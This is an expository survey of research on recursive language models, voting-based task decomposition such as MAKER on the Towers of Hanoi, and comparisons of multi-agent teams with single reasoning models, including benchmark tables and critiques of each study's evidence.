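| OpenCode with a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
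| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents, at 6 to 11 million tokens, did not fit in its 272,000-token context window. The OOLONG-Pairs inputs had only 32,000 tokens and did fit, so its score of 0.1 there reflects the difficulty of the task. The recursive system at depth 3 cost about two and a half times as much as GPT-5 alone, but spending that money on two more attempts by GPT-5 would hardly have closed a 76-point gap.

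More than half of the gain on OOLONG-Pairs came from giving the model a Python session, which raised the score from 0.1 to 43.9 without any sub-calls. Adding sub-calls raised it to 58.0 at depth 1 and 76.0 at depth 3, and halved the cost at depth 1. The improvement from depth 1 to depth 3 is the clearest evidence for deeper recursion, but it is based on 20 questions.

On OOLONG, GPT-5's score fell from 44.0 to 36.0 with the Python session alone, but rose to 56.0 when sub-calls were added. Zhang and colleagues examined runs with a different model, Qwen3-Coder, and found that it used sub-calls to work out the type of each entry and relied on keywords when it couldn't make sub-calls. Increasing the depth from 1 to 3 changed the score by only two points, or about one of the test's 50 tasks.

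Costs varied widely between runs. At depth 2 on OOLONG, the mean was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25, because a few runs went on for a long time without finding an answer. The paper lists the same mean and standard deviation for BrowseComp-Plus and OOLONG at depth 3, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

### Where recursion adds little

OpenCode had the highest score on BrowseComp-Plus, 94.0, but it answered only three or four more of the 150 questions correctly than the recursive system. A system that can search a file for the right documents evidently needs little recursion, since it can read the few relevant ones itself. On OOLONG-Pairs, where searching doesn't help, OpenCode scored 4.8.

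Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters, did best on CodeQA without sub-calls, scoring 66.0 at depth 0 and then 56.0, 54.0 and 44.0 as the depth increased. On OOLONG, its score rose from 43.5 to 48.0 with one level of sub-calls and fell to 26.0 with two. Zhang and colleagues attributed the declines to mistakes in its code, which multiply when every sub-call also writes code. Those mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because its score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.0 at depth 2.

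Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Both models found a hidden phrase every time when they read the text directly. With the recursive system, DeepSeek's success rate fell to 85 percent at depth 1 and 70 percent at depth 2, while Kimi's fell to 90 percent at depth 1. On OOLONG, Kimi scored 86.6 without the recursive system, 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2.

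DeepSeek's score on OOLONG rose from 0 alone to 42.1 at depth 1 and 33.7 at depth 2, but this is poor evidence that recursion improved its reading. According to an appendix, DeepSeek alone had found the answers but scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Wang used 20 examples per condition and ran each once, so the difference between Kimi's two depths is about one example. The texts also had at most 65,536 tokens, half the length in the original test, which favours reading them whole.

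One failure shows how a sub-call can lose its context. Asked to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text, DeepSeek at depth 2 answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, the counts of protons or neutrons that make an atomic nucleus especially stable. A model that received the question without the text might well give this answer.

Recursion was also slow. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find the hidden phrase without recursion, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Some of this delay is avoidable, because Zhang and colleagues' software waits for each sub-call to finish before starting the next, even when the calls don't depend on each other.

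### Training a model to make the calls

The models in these tests had not been trained to work this way. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on runs by the much larger Qwen3-Coder, a form of distillation in which the trained model still splits up the task. They collected 2,250 runs on 750 tasks and dropped those that scored zero or finished in a single turn, which left about 1,000. They also used a program to correct common mistakes, such as marking the final answer incorrectly, which happened in 16 percent of turns.

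The training covered only the root's job of writing code and deciding when to make sub-calls, because the model could already answer sub-calls, which is ordinary language-model work. The trained model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, beat the untrained model in the same recursive system by a median of 28 percent across the four tests, and ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes. The training tasks came from a different collection, so the model had learned a more general skill than passing these tests.

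Another experiment used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find and reproduce repeated passages. The training texts had up to 64,000 tokens and two passages to track, but the trained model also improved on texts of up to a million tokens with eight passages. A procedure that loops over a text can work at any length, so this kind of skill should carry over to longer texts better than most.

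### How far recursion can shrink the context

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied a simpler system mathematically. A model can pause its work and *call* itself on a subproblem in a new context. The call *returns* only the answer, and the software discards the reasoning behind it. The paused contexts may take up a lot of storage, but the model only has to read the active one.

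Their main theorem is that this system can carry out any computation of *T* steps on an input of *n* tokens with an active context of

n + O(log T)

tokens. The second term means some fixed multiple of the logarithm of *T*. For a trillion steps, the logarithm to base 2 is about 40. A model that writes all its reasoning into one context needs vastly more room, at least about a million tokens for a trillion steps if constant factors are ignored.

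One of the two proofs turns a computation into questions about its earlier steps. The content of one memory location after step 900 depends on a few facts about the computer's state after step 899. A call can get those facts through further calls, and each fact depends in turn on facts about step 898. Each call needs to store only the input, a step number and a memory location, and the last two take few digits to write down.

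The saving applies only to the active context. Calls still have to read whatever parts of the input they need, so this kind of recursion doesn't remove the work of reading a long document. The depth and number of calls can also be enormous. If each call makes three more calls about the previous step and the answers aren't stored for reuse, a computation of 40 steps needs 3⁴⁰ calls at the lowest level, or about 12 billion billion.

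Yang and colleagues also proved that a fixed number of levels gives no more power than one context that the model repeatedly summarises. The theorem is about what the best possible model could do, so it doesn't rule out the gap in GPT-5's scores on OOLONG-Pairs, where one level of sub-calls scored 58.0 and the compaction agent 0.1. The compaction agent also used a much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, to write its summaries.

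For the same reason, the main theorem doesn't show that a model will find a good way to split a problem. It starts from a procedure that already solves the problem and shows that a suitable model could carry it out in small pieces. Someone still has to discover the procedure, which is what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about. A human supervisor could also approve every piece in the proof without learning what the computation was for, as in the Chinese room thought experiment.

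### Models trained on ready-made splits

The researchers supplied the splits in this paper's experiments too. In the first, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve logic puzzles by deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true. If the conditions concern who is coming to dinner, for example, the model might assume that Ann is coming and call itself on the simplified puzzle. If the answer is no, it tries again with Ann absent. A standard algorithm generated all the training examples. The model got 98 percent of easy puzzles right, 95 percent of medium ones and 64 percent of hard ones, which were longer than any in its training. GPT-4o scored 69.9, 55.2 and 48.8 percent, and guessing would score 50. GPT-4o had no such training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion.

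In the second experiment, small models learned to reproduce an exact solver's searches for who wins from a given position in Go on a 4-by-4 board. This comparison was fairer because every model trained on the same searches. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced 38.5 percent correctly, compared with 5.6 percent for a model that kept erasing and summarising its work and 1.0 percent for a chain-of-thought model. On positions like those in training, the recursive model's context never exceeded 54 tokens, while the chain-of-thought model's reached 16,356.

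In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues asked whether hiding the rest of the work from a model also changes what it learns. They trained two small models on arithmetic problems such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is kept as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model saw the full record of the calculation so far, and the other saw only the current subproblem.

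With enough training data, the recursive model and the chain-of-thought model did equally well on new sums of the same kind. But when the record of a calculation was 25 to 50 percent longer than any in training, the recursive model got 99.3 percent right and the chain-of-thought model 24.5 percent. At more than five times the training length, the recursive model got 76.4 percent right and the chain-of-thought model 9.7 percent, which is about what guessing a digit would give.

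To find out why, the researchers planted shortcuts in the training data. In one version, a number from deep inside the calculation always equaled the final answer. They broke this link in the test. The chain-of-thought model gave the planted number 92.7 percent of the time and was right 7.0 percent of the time, while the recursive model was right 87.3 percent of the time. The recursive model could not have learned to copy the number, because the number was never in its context when it needed the answer. In the 2023 experiment on faithfulness, separate contexts had similarly kept a user's wrong suggestion out of the subanswers.

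This is good evidence that a context limit is useful, but the conditions were favorable. Yang and colleagues proved that the recursive model's answers carry over to any larger problem made of subproblems it has already learned. The proof doesn't cover new kinds of subproblem, and the model seems to have had trouble even with longer versions of familiar ones at the greatest lengths. The subproblems were also self-contained, because each came from a formula with the brackets already in place.

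### When the model has to find the split

The tests by Zhang and colleagues address the harder question more directly, since the root chose its own splits. It was given instructions that suggested cutting the text into chunks, asking a model about each and combining the answers, along with worked code examples. On OOLONG, such examples improved both the first split and the final score, even when they came from unrelated tasks. The root could often recover from a bad first split, but that split still affected how well it did.

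The instructions also had to suit the model. Those written for GPT-5 led Qwen3-Coder to make thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks until the researchers added a warning about the cost.

They also tried LongCoT-Mini, a set of problems made of subproblems that depend on one another. These problems are hard because they require long reasoning, not because the input is long. The table gives the percentage solved by GPT-5.2 alone, by the recursive system at depth 1, and by the same system with hints on how to split the problems.

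| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive | Recursive, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |

In chess and logic, the system needed almost no help. Code alone may explain much of this, since a program can search through chess moves without sub-calls. The comparison had no depth-0 version to test this explanation. In mathematics and computer science, the recursive system solved far fewer problems than the model alone until people told it how to split them. Even then, it solved only about six percentage points more than GPT-5.2 alone.

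## How errors build up over many steps, and how voting corrects them

A recursive system can make thousands of sub-calls on one question, and in many tasks a single wrong result can make the final answer wrong. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If its errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance that all 1,000 steps are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

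The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculated how many steps a model with accuracy *p* per step can complete with probability *s*:

H = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent accuracy the number rises to about 693 steps, and at 99.99 percent to about 6,931. An ordinary benchmark of short questions would barely distinguish the last two models.

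### Accuracy that falls along the way

The formula assumes constant accuracy, but in tests accuracy often fell as tasks got longer. EleutherAI had GPT-3 evaluate nested expressions such as (6 × (5 × 2 − 3) − 9), either directly or by writing out one operation at a time.

| Levels of nesting | Right, direct answer | Right, step by step | Steps that were wrong | Malformed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
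| 1 | 15.40% | 66.35% | 33.78% | 4.50% |
| 2 | 4.40% | 39.45% | 59.28% | 25.75% |
| 3 | 1.60% | 17.20% | 79.61% | 46.25% |

Writing out the steps helped at every depth. Padding the direct prompt with spaces to the same length did not help, so the gain came from the steps rather than the extra length. But the share of wrong steps more than doubled as the depth rose from one level to three, and EleutherAI suspected that the steps had become too complex for the model.

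In a second test, separate model calls broke down functions defined in terms of other functions and combined the results. Accuracy was 22.0 percent at depth 1, 5.7 at depth 2 and 0.9 at depth 3, compared with 2.8, 0.6 and 0 for direct answers. The scores with decomposition may be too low, because EleutherAI's example prompt for combining results contains arithmetic errors, such as 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 = 35 + 38 = 76. On mathematical word problems, where GPT-3 also had to work out which steps to take, its accuracy stayed close to the 20 percent expected from guessing.

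Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

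Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, models made more errors on later turns, and larger models were just as susceptible. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context reduced the problem, which gives some support for limiting context. Reasoning models did not have the problem. When the researchers gave models many words at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 432.

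### One move per call

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined very small steps with voting in a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. According to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article by Cognizant, whose AI laboratory led the work on MAKER, researchers at Apple had found that reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

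MAKER makes each move as follows:

1. A model call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the new position.
2. The software discards any reply that is malformed or too long, and asks again.
3. It keeps sampling replies until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes.
4. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

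If each vote is right with probability *p*, the right answer wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

The reason is that every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, in which the wrong answer wins. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it equals the odds in favour of the right answer.

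With *p* = 0.99, a lead of *k* votes gives odds of 99ᵏ to 1 that a move is correct. A lead of two gives odds of 9,801 to 1, which makes an error almost certain over a million moves. A lead of three gives 970,299 to 1, so about one error is expected in the 20-disk puzzle, and the chance of none is 34 percent. A lead of four raises that chance to 99 percent. Because each additional vote multiplies the odds by 99, a trillion-step task would need a lead of only seven for the same reliability.

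The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally hard, and that all wrong votes go to the same answer. The last assumption is pessimistic, since the correct answer wins more easily when wrong votes are split among several answers.

Voting works well here because the pieces are small. Votes count together only if they match exactly, and a call that makes 1,000 moves at 99 percent accuracy per move almost never gets them all right. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, such calls would cost about 23,000 times as much as one call per move with the same *k*.

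### The million-move run

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* measured error rates on a sample of moves, then estimated what each model would cost for a 95 percent chance of a perfect solution. The table gives some of these estimates.

| Model | Errors per move | Lead needed (*k*) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
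| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |

MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, because access to the cheaper gpt-oss-20B was less reliable. With an error rate of 0.22 percent and a required lead of three votes, the formula gives about a 99 percent chance of a perfect solution. In the run, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The great majority of moves needed only the minimum three votes, and the number still undecided fell steeply with each further round. One move, number 10,241, took 18 votes. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong replies, the model read one peg upside down, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of these replies then listed disk 13 at one end of the peg and some at the other, so votes for the same wrong move were counted as two different answers.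 Voting on the move alone would have combined them.

Discarding suspicious replies, such as very long ones, also helped. About one in a thousand short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies longer than roughly 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it, found three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Without the filter, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than would be expected if their errors were independent.

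### A plan supplied in advance

The run is strong evidence that many small calls can carry out a known procedure reliably. It provides little evidence about whether anyone can work out how to split an unfamiliar task, because the researchers supplied both the split and the strategy. Under that strategy, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move was of another disk, and otherwise makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. An ordinary program can follow that rule in a few lines, at almost no cost and with no voting. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledged this and said they used the puzzle to test how far model calls could scale. Cognizant described planning and generating ideas as the next step.

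The puzzle was also unusually well suited to voting. Every move had one right answer, so software could count identical replies. Two good summaries of a chapter will rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggested that another model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but that model would add errors of its own. The puzzle's current position also contained everything the next call needed. In most tasks, it is harder for one agent to hand over its work completely, as the players in Ought's relays found.

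In a smaller trial, the model chose the splits itself. The system multiplied two large numbers by proposing ways to divide the problem into two simpler ones, voting on the proposals, and repeating this up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. This is closer to factored cognition, although long multiplication has well-known splits that a model could have learned in training.

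### When the samples share an error

If each vote chooses between two answers and is right with probability *p* below one half, voting makes the result worse. With *p* = 0.4, accuracy falls from 40 percent for a single vote to 23 percent when voting continues until one answer leads by three, and to 2 percent when the required lead is ten.

A task can have a low average error rate and still contain such a step. In an invented example, a task has 999 easy steps with an error rate of 0.1 percent and one hard step with an error rate of 60 percent. The average error rate is 0.16 percent, lower than GPT-4.1 mini's on the Towers of Hanoi. But even if the winning answer at every step must lead by three votes, the system fails about 77 percent of the time, almost always on the hard step.

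In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle where the player swaps two rows of *n* pieces by sliding and jumping them. It takes only (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for *n* = 13. They again supplied the strategy and used one call per move. They required a lead of three votes but did not use MAKER's filter for suspicious replies. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle.

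| Method | *n* = 11 | *n* = 12 | *n* = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One move per call, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Most moves were easy, but from *n* = 12 onwards o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Whether a puzzle contained such a move mattered more than its length. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved *n* = 14 every time and *n* = 16 in 96 percent of runs, but never solved *n* = 15.

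LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's own method, gives the model slightly more context when the samples disagree. The model then predicts eight moves ahead from both the current and the previous position, and the software chooses the current move by a vote among these predictions. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model has a chance to notice and correct. This made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves but corrected many of the hard ones, so the smallest possible pieces were too small for this puzzle.

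The same problem limits any vote among samples from one model. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the number of independent votes that *N* correlated ones are worth as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two votes. If ρ is 0.2, nine votes are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than five. As the samples multiply, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) draws the conclusion that a system should examine the reasoning behind the answers as well as count them.

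Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé found that models largely struggled with different moves, so a mixed group might have done better. But on the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

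### Attempts on less regular work

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes small steps and voting for business tasks. Its guarantees assume that each step has an error rate below one half and that errors are independent. It justifies the independence assumption by using different random seeds and sampling settings. These vary the wording of replies, but they would not help with the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, where the model was consistently wrong. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a general theory that fits MAKER's design, but it covers agents whose answers go missing, not agents that are confidently wrong.

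Tax decisions are a more realistic test, because the steps differ and depend on one another. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of value-added tax, varies how many workers share the same chain of decisions. If a worker puts a product in the wrong category, the mistake can also affect the tax rate and any exemption. The study therefore treats multiplying the accuracies of the steps as a rough estimate of overall accuracy, which can be too high or too low. With five steps at 90 percent accuracy, for example, 59 percent of cases would be fully correct if the errors were independent, but 90 percent would be if all the errors fell on the same tenth of the cases.

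### Chains and trees

A chain of steps, such as the moves that solve the Towers of Hanoi, fails if any step is wrong. In a tree, the effect of a wrong answer at a leaf depends on how the level above combines the answers. Suppose a question has 11 independent subquestions, each answered correctly 95 percent of the time. If the final answer needs all of them to be correct, as a sum does, it is right 57 percent of the time, but if it needs only a majority, it is right more than 99.99 percent of the time.

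Many combinations fall between these extremes. The question about the Euro 2012 host city could still be answered correctly with an extra author, and an average over hundreds of rubric items hardly changes if a judge marks one wrongly. In the frog tree, using half the true cell volume doubles the final count, which may still be good enough for an estimate. But under Ought's weakest-link rule, one wrongly rejected step is enough to make the final result wrong.

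A majority vote can give the wrong answer when it is taken in stages. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers in three groups of three, where each group reports to a lead and the leads report to a supervisor. Suppose five of the nine workers are right, three under the first lead and one under each of the others. If each lead passes up only the majority verdict, the supervisor gets one right verdict and two wrong ones, and chooses the wrong answer. The supervisor can choose the right one if the leads pass up their vote counts instead, because the right answer then has five of the nine votes.

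## Teams of agents against a single reasoning model, 2024–2026

A hierarchy of workers, leads and a supervisor is worth running only if it is *competitive*, meaning that it matches the best system that doesn't split up the task, at an acceptable cost. For example, a team that scores 80 percent for $10 a task is not obviously better than a single model that scores 78 percent for $1. Ought had expected that systems built for inspection would struggle to compete.

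A single model became much harder for a team of agents to beat in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct final answers, without prescribing the steps. Such a model can learn to split a problem into parts as it writes out its reasoning, solve one part, find that the split doesn't help, and try a different split.

A single reasoning model keeps everything it has written in its context, so it doesn't have to write self-contained questions or explain partial results to another agent. It gets much of the benefit of splitting up a task with little coordination overhead. A team may still do better when the material doesn't fit into one context, as with recursive language models, or when agents can work on several parts at once.

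### An experiment with matched budgets

Many comparisons of teams with single agents also vary the prompts, tools or computation, so they can't isolate the effect of teamwork. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to hold these constant. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. There were five arrangements:

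- A *single agent* does all the work in one context.
- *Independent* agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- *Centralised* agents report to a coordinator, which hands out work and checks the results over several rounds.
- *Decentralised* agents all exchange messages and try to agree.
- *Hybrid* teams have a coordinator and also some direct messages between agents.

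Each arrangement had the same total step limit, so each team member got fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over the models.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
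| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations. A single agent took these topics in turn and covered too little of the material. Centralised teams gained 28 points, and independent teams, whose members never communicated, gained about 20, so most of the benefit came from working in parallel.

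In Minecraft, each action depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks on the grid and crafted the wall, all in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. The messages between agents used up budget they needed for the task.

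Decentralised teams scored slightly higher than single agents on web research (35 percent) and office tasks (66 percent), but scored only 33 percent in Minecraft. Across all tasks and team types, the average relative change from using a team was −0.3 percent.

Kim and colleagues concluded that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes about 45 percent of the tasks. Their own data include exceptions. Decentralised teams did better than the single agent on office tasks, where it already scored 63 percent, and centralised teams did worse than it on command-line tasks, where it scored 34 percent.

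The statistical support is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The strictest tests gave the most support to the finding that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, which doesn't show whether teamwork helps. They did not support the term for a shrinking benefit from extra agents, probably because there were only six kinds of task.

The token budgets may not have matched. Kim and colleagues give an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every arrangement, but their figures for successes per thousand tokens imply that hybrid teams used nearly five times as many tokens as single agents. Any such mismatch favoured the teams, so their losses are stronger evidence than they would be under equal budgets, and their gains are weaker evidence. 4,800 tokens is also only about 3,600 words, far less than a reasoning model can write on a hard problem,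 so the experiment doesn't show how a team compares with a single model that thinks for an hour.

### Overhead and errors among agents

The same experiment measured how much extra work the teams did. A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Error amplification | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 1.0 | – |
| Independent | 11.4 | 17.2 | 0% |
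| Decentralised | 26.1 | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 5.1 | 12.4% |

The 17.2 for independent teams is an estimate, from the records of the runs, of how much extra work errors caused as they spread. It isn't a ratio of wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues found that teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Error amplification didn't predict performance once they had accounted for other factors.

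Still, checking by a coordinator seems to help. Centralised teams failed to use information established earlier at a rate of 8.3 percent, compared with 24.1 percent for independent teams. The independent teams did not vote on their answers, so their results are not evidence against the voting rule in MAKER.

Kim and colleagues summarised the growth in turns, *T*, with the number of agents, *n*, as

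T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 36 turns for four agents and 157 for ten, though the second figure is an extrapolation because the formula comes from averages for teams of up to four. Doubling a large team roughly triples the number of turns, somewhat less than the fourfold growth in pairs that Brooks described. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams of the small model Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

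*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents developing applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. Total token use kept rising as the team grew, so the low figure per agent doesn't mean that eight agents use fewer tokens than one.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined how teams go wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises their study of more than 1,600 runs on seven systems, which found 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

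- **System design.** The task is ambiguous, a role is unclear or a constraint is missing.
- **Misalignment between agents.** Messages go astray, goals conflict, or agents work from different versions of the facts.
- **Verification.** Agents check the output badly or not at all.

The first group resembles the trouble Ought's participants had writing questions that a stranger could answer. Clearer roles and better coordination did not remove the failures, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Cemri and colleagues also doubted that stronger models alone would remove them, comparing the teams to organisations of capable people that fail because of their structure. Causes often interact and can be hard to isolate, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) assigns several labels to a single failure.

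A stronger single agent may avoid these problems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites a finding by Xu and colleagues (2026) that single agents with the same tools and documents often matched or beat teams at much lower cost.

### Research teams and coding teams

In June 2025 two AI companies published apparently opposite advice within a day of each other. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, gives parts of it to subagents that work in parallel, and combines what they find. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), in which co-founder Walden Yan advised developers to rule out most designs of this kind.

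Anthropic intended its team of agents for broad research with many separate things to look up. In one test, the task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while a single agent searched slowly and failed. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone.

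Anthropic's teams also typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while its single agents used about 4 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens. The 90.2 percent gain therefore combines the benefit of splitting the task with that of using more tokens, and Anthropic reported no comparison at equal token use.

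In early versions of the system, the lead agent sometimes gave its subagents only a short instruction, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. It also added rules about team size, because an early version had created 50 subagents for a simple query. The rules call for one agent to find a simple fact and possibly more than ten for complex research.

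Anthropic also tried separate judges for different qualities of a research report, such as accuracy and completeness. A single call that judged all of them was more consistent and agreed more closely with human judgments, which is weak evidence against factored evaluation for this kind of text.

Yan was writing about coding, and his example is a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird, in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One subagent builds the background and another builds the bird. The first makes scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine them. Giving both subagents the original request helps them understand the game, but they may still choose clashing visual styles because neither sees the other's work.

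Yan drew two principles from this. Agents should share their full working records as well as their messages, and developers should remember that every action involves unstated decisions. Choosing a pipe's colour, for example, commits the rest of the game to a style. He recommended having a single agent work through the task in order, with another model compressing its history if the task became too long. Strict factored cognition breaks the first principle by design.

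Both accounts come from companies describing their own products. Anthropic's main figure comes from an evaluation that outsiders can't repeat, and Yan gave no measurements. The two disagreed less than their titles suggest. Anthropic thought most coding tasks had too few independent parts for a team, and Yan accepted subagents that answered a well-defined question and wrote no code, which was how Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, used them at the time. Agents can read different documents independently, but their choices have to fit together when they write parts of the same program.

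By April 2026, Yan had written a follow-up, *Multi-Agents* (2026), and Cognition announced that the situation had changed and that Devin now used teams of agents for a few specific purposes. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), the revised advice allows extra agents to research or review, as long as only one agent writes.

### Models trained to direct copies

Anthropic improved delegation mostly by rewriting instructions. Developers can also train a model to delegate, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2.5, which directs copies of itself in parallel as an "agent swarm". Through training, a model can learn from results when to split a task, instead of relying on written rules. But it may stop splitting tasks if it is rewarded only for the final answer. In Liang and colleagues' experiment on competition mathematics, the model gradually returned to solving problems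 directly unless it had to propose at least three subproblems.

*SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well models direct subagents. It measures how many subagents run at once on average, and how much faster the work finishes than if the same steps had run one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but it sped up the work no more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Starting many subagents saves little time if they repeat one another's work or the model directing them has to wait for a slow one.

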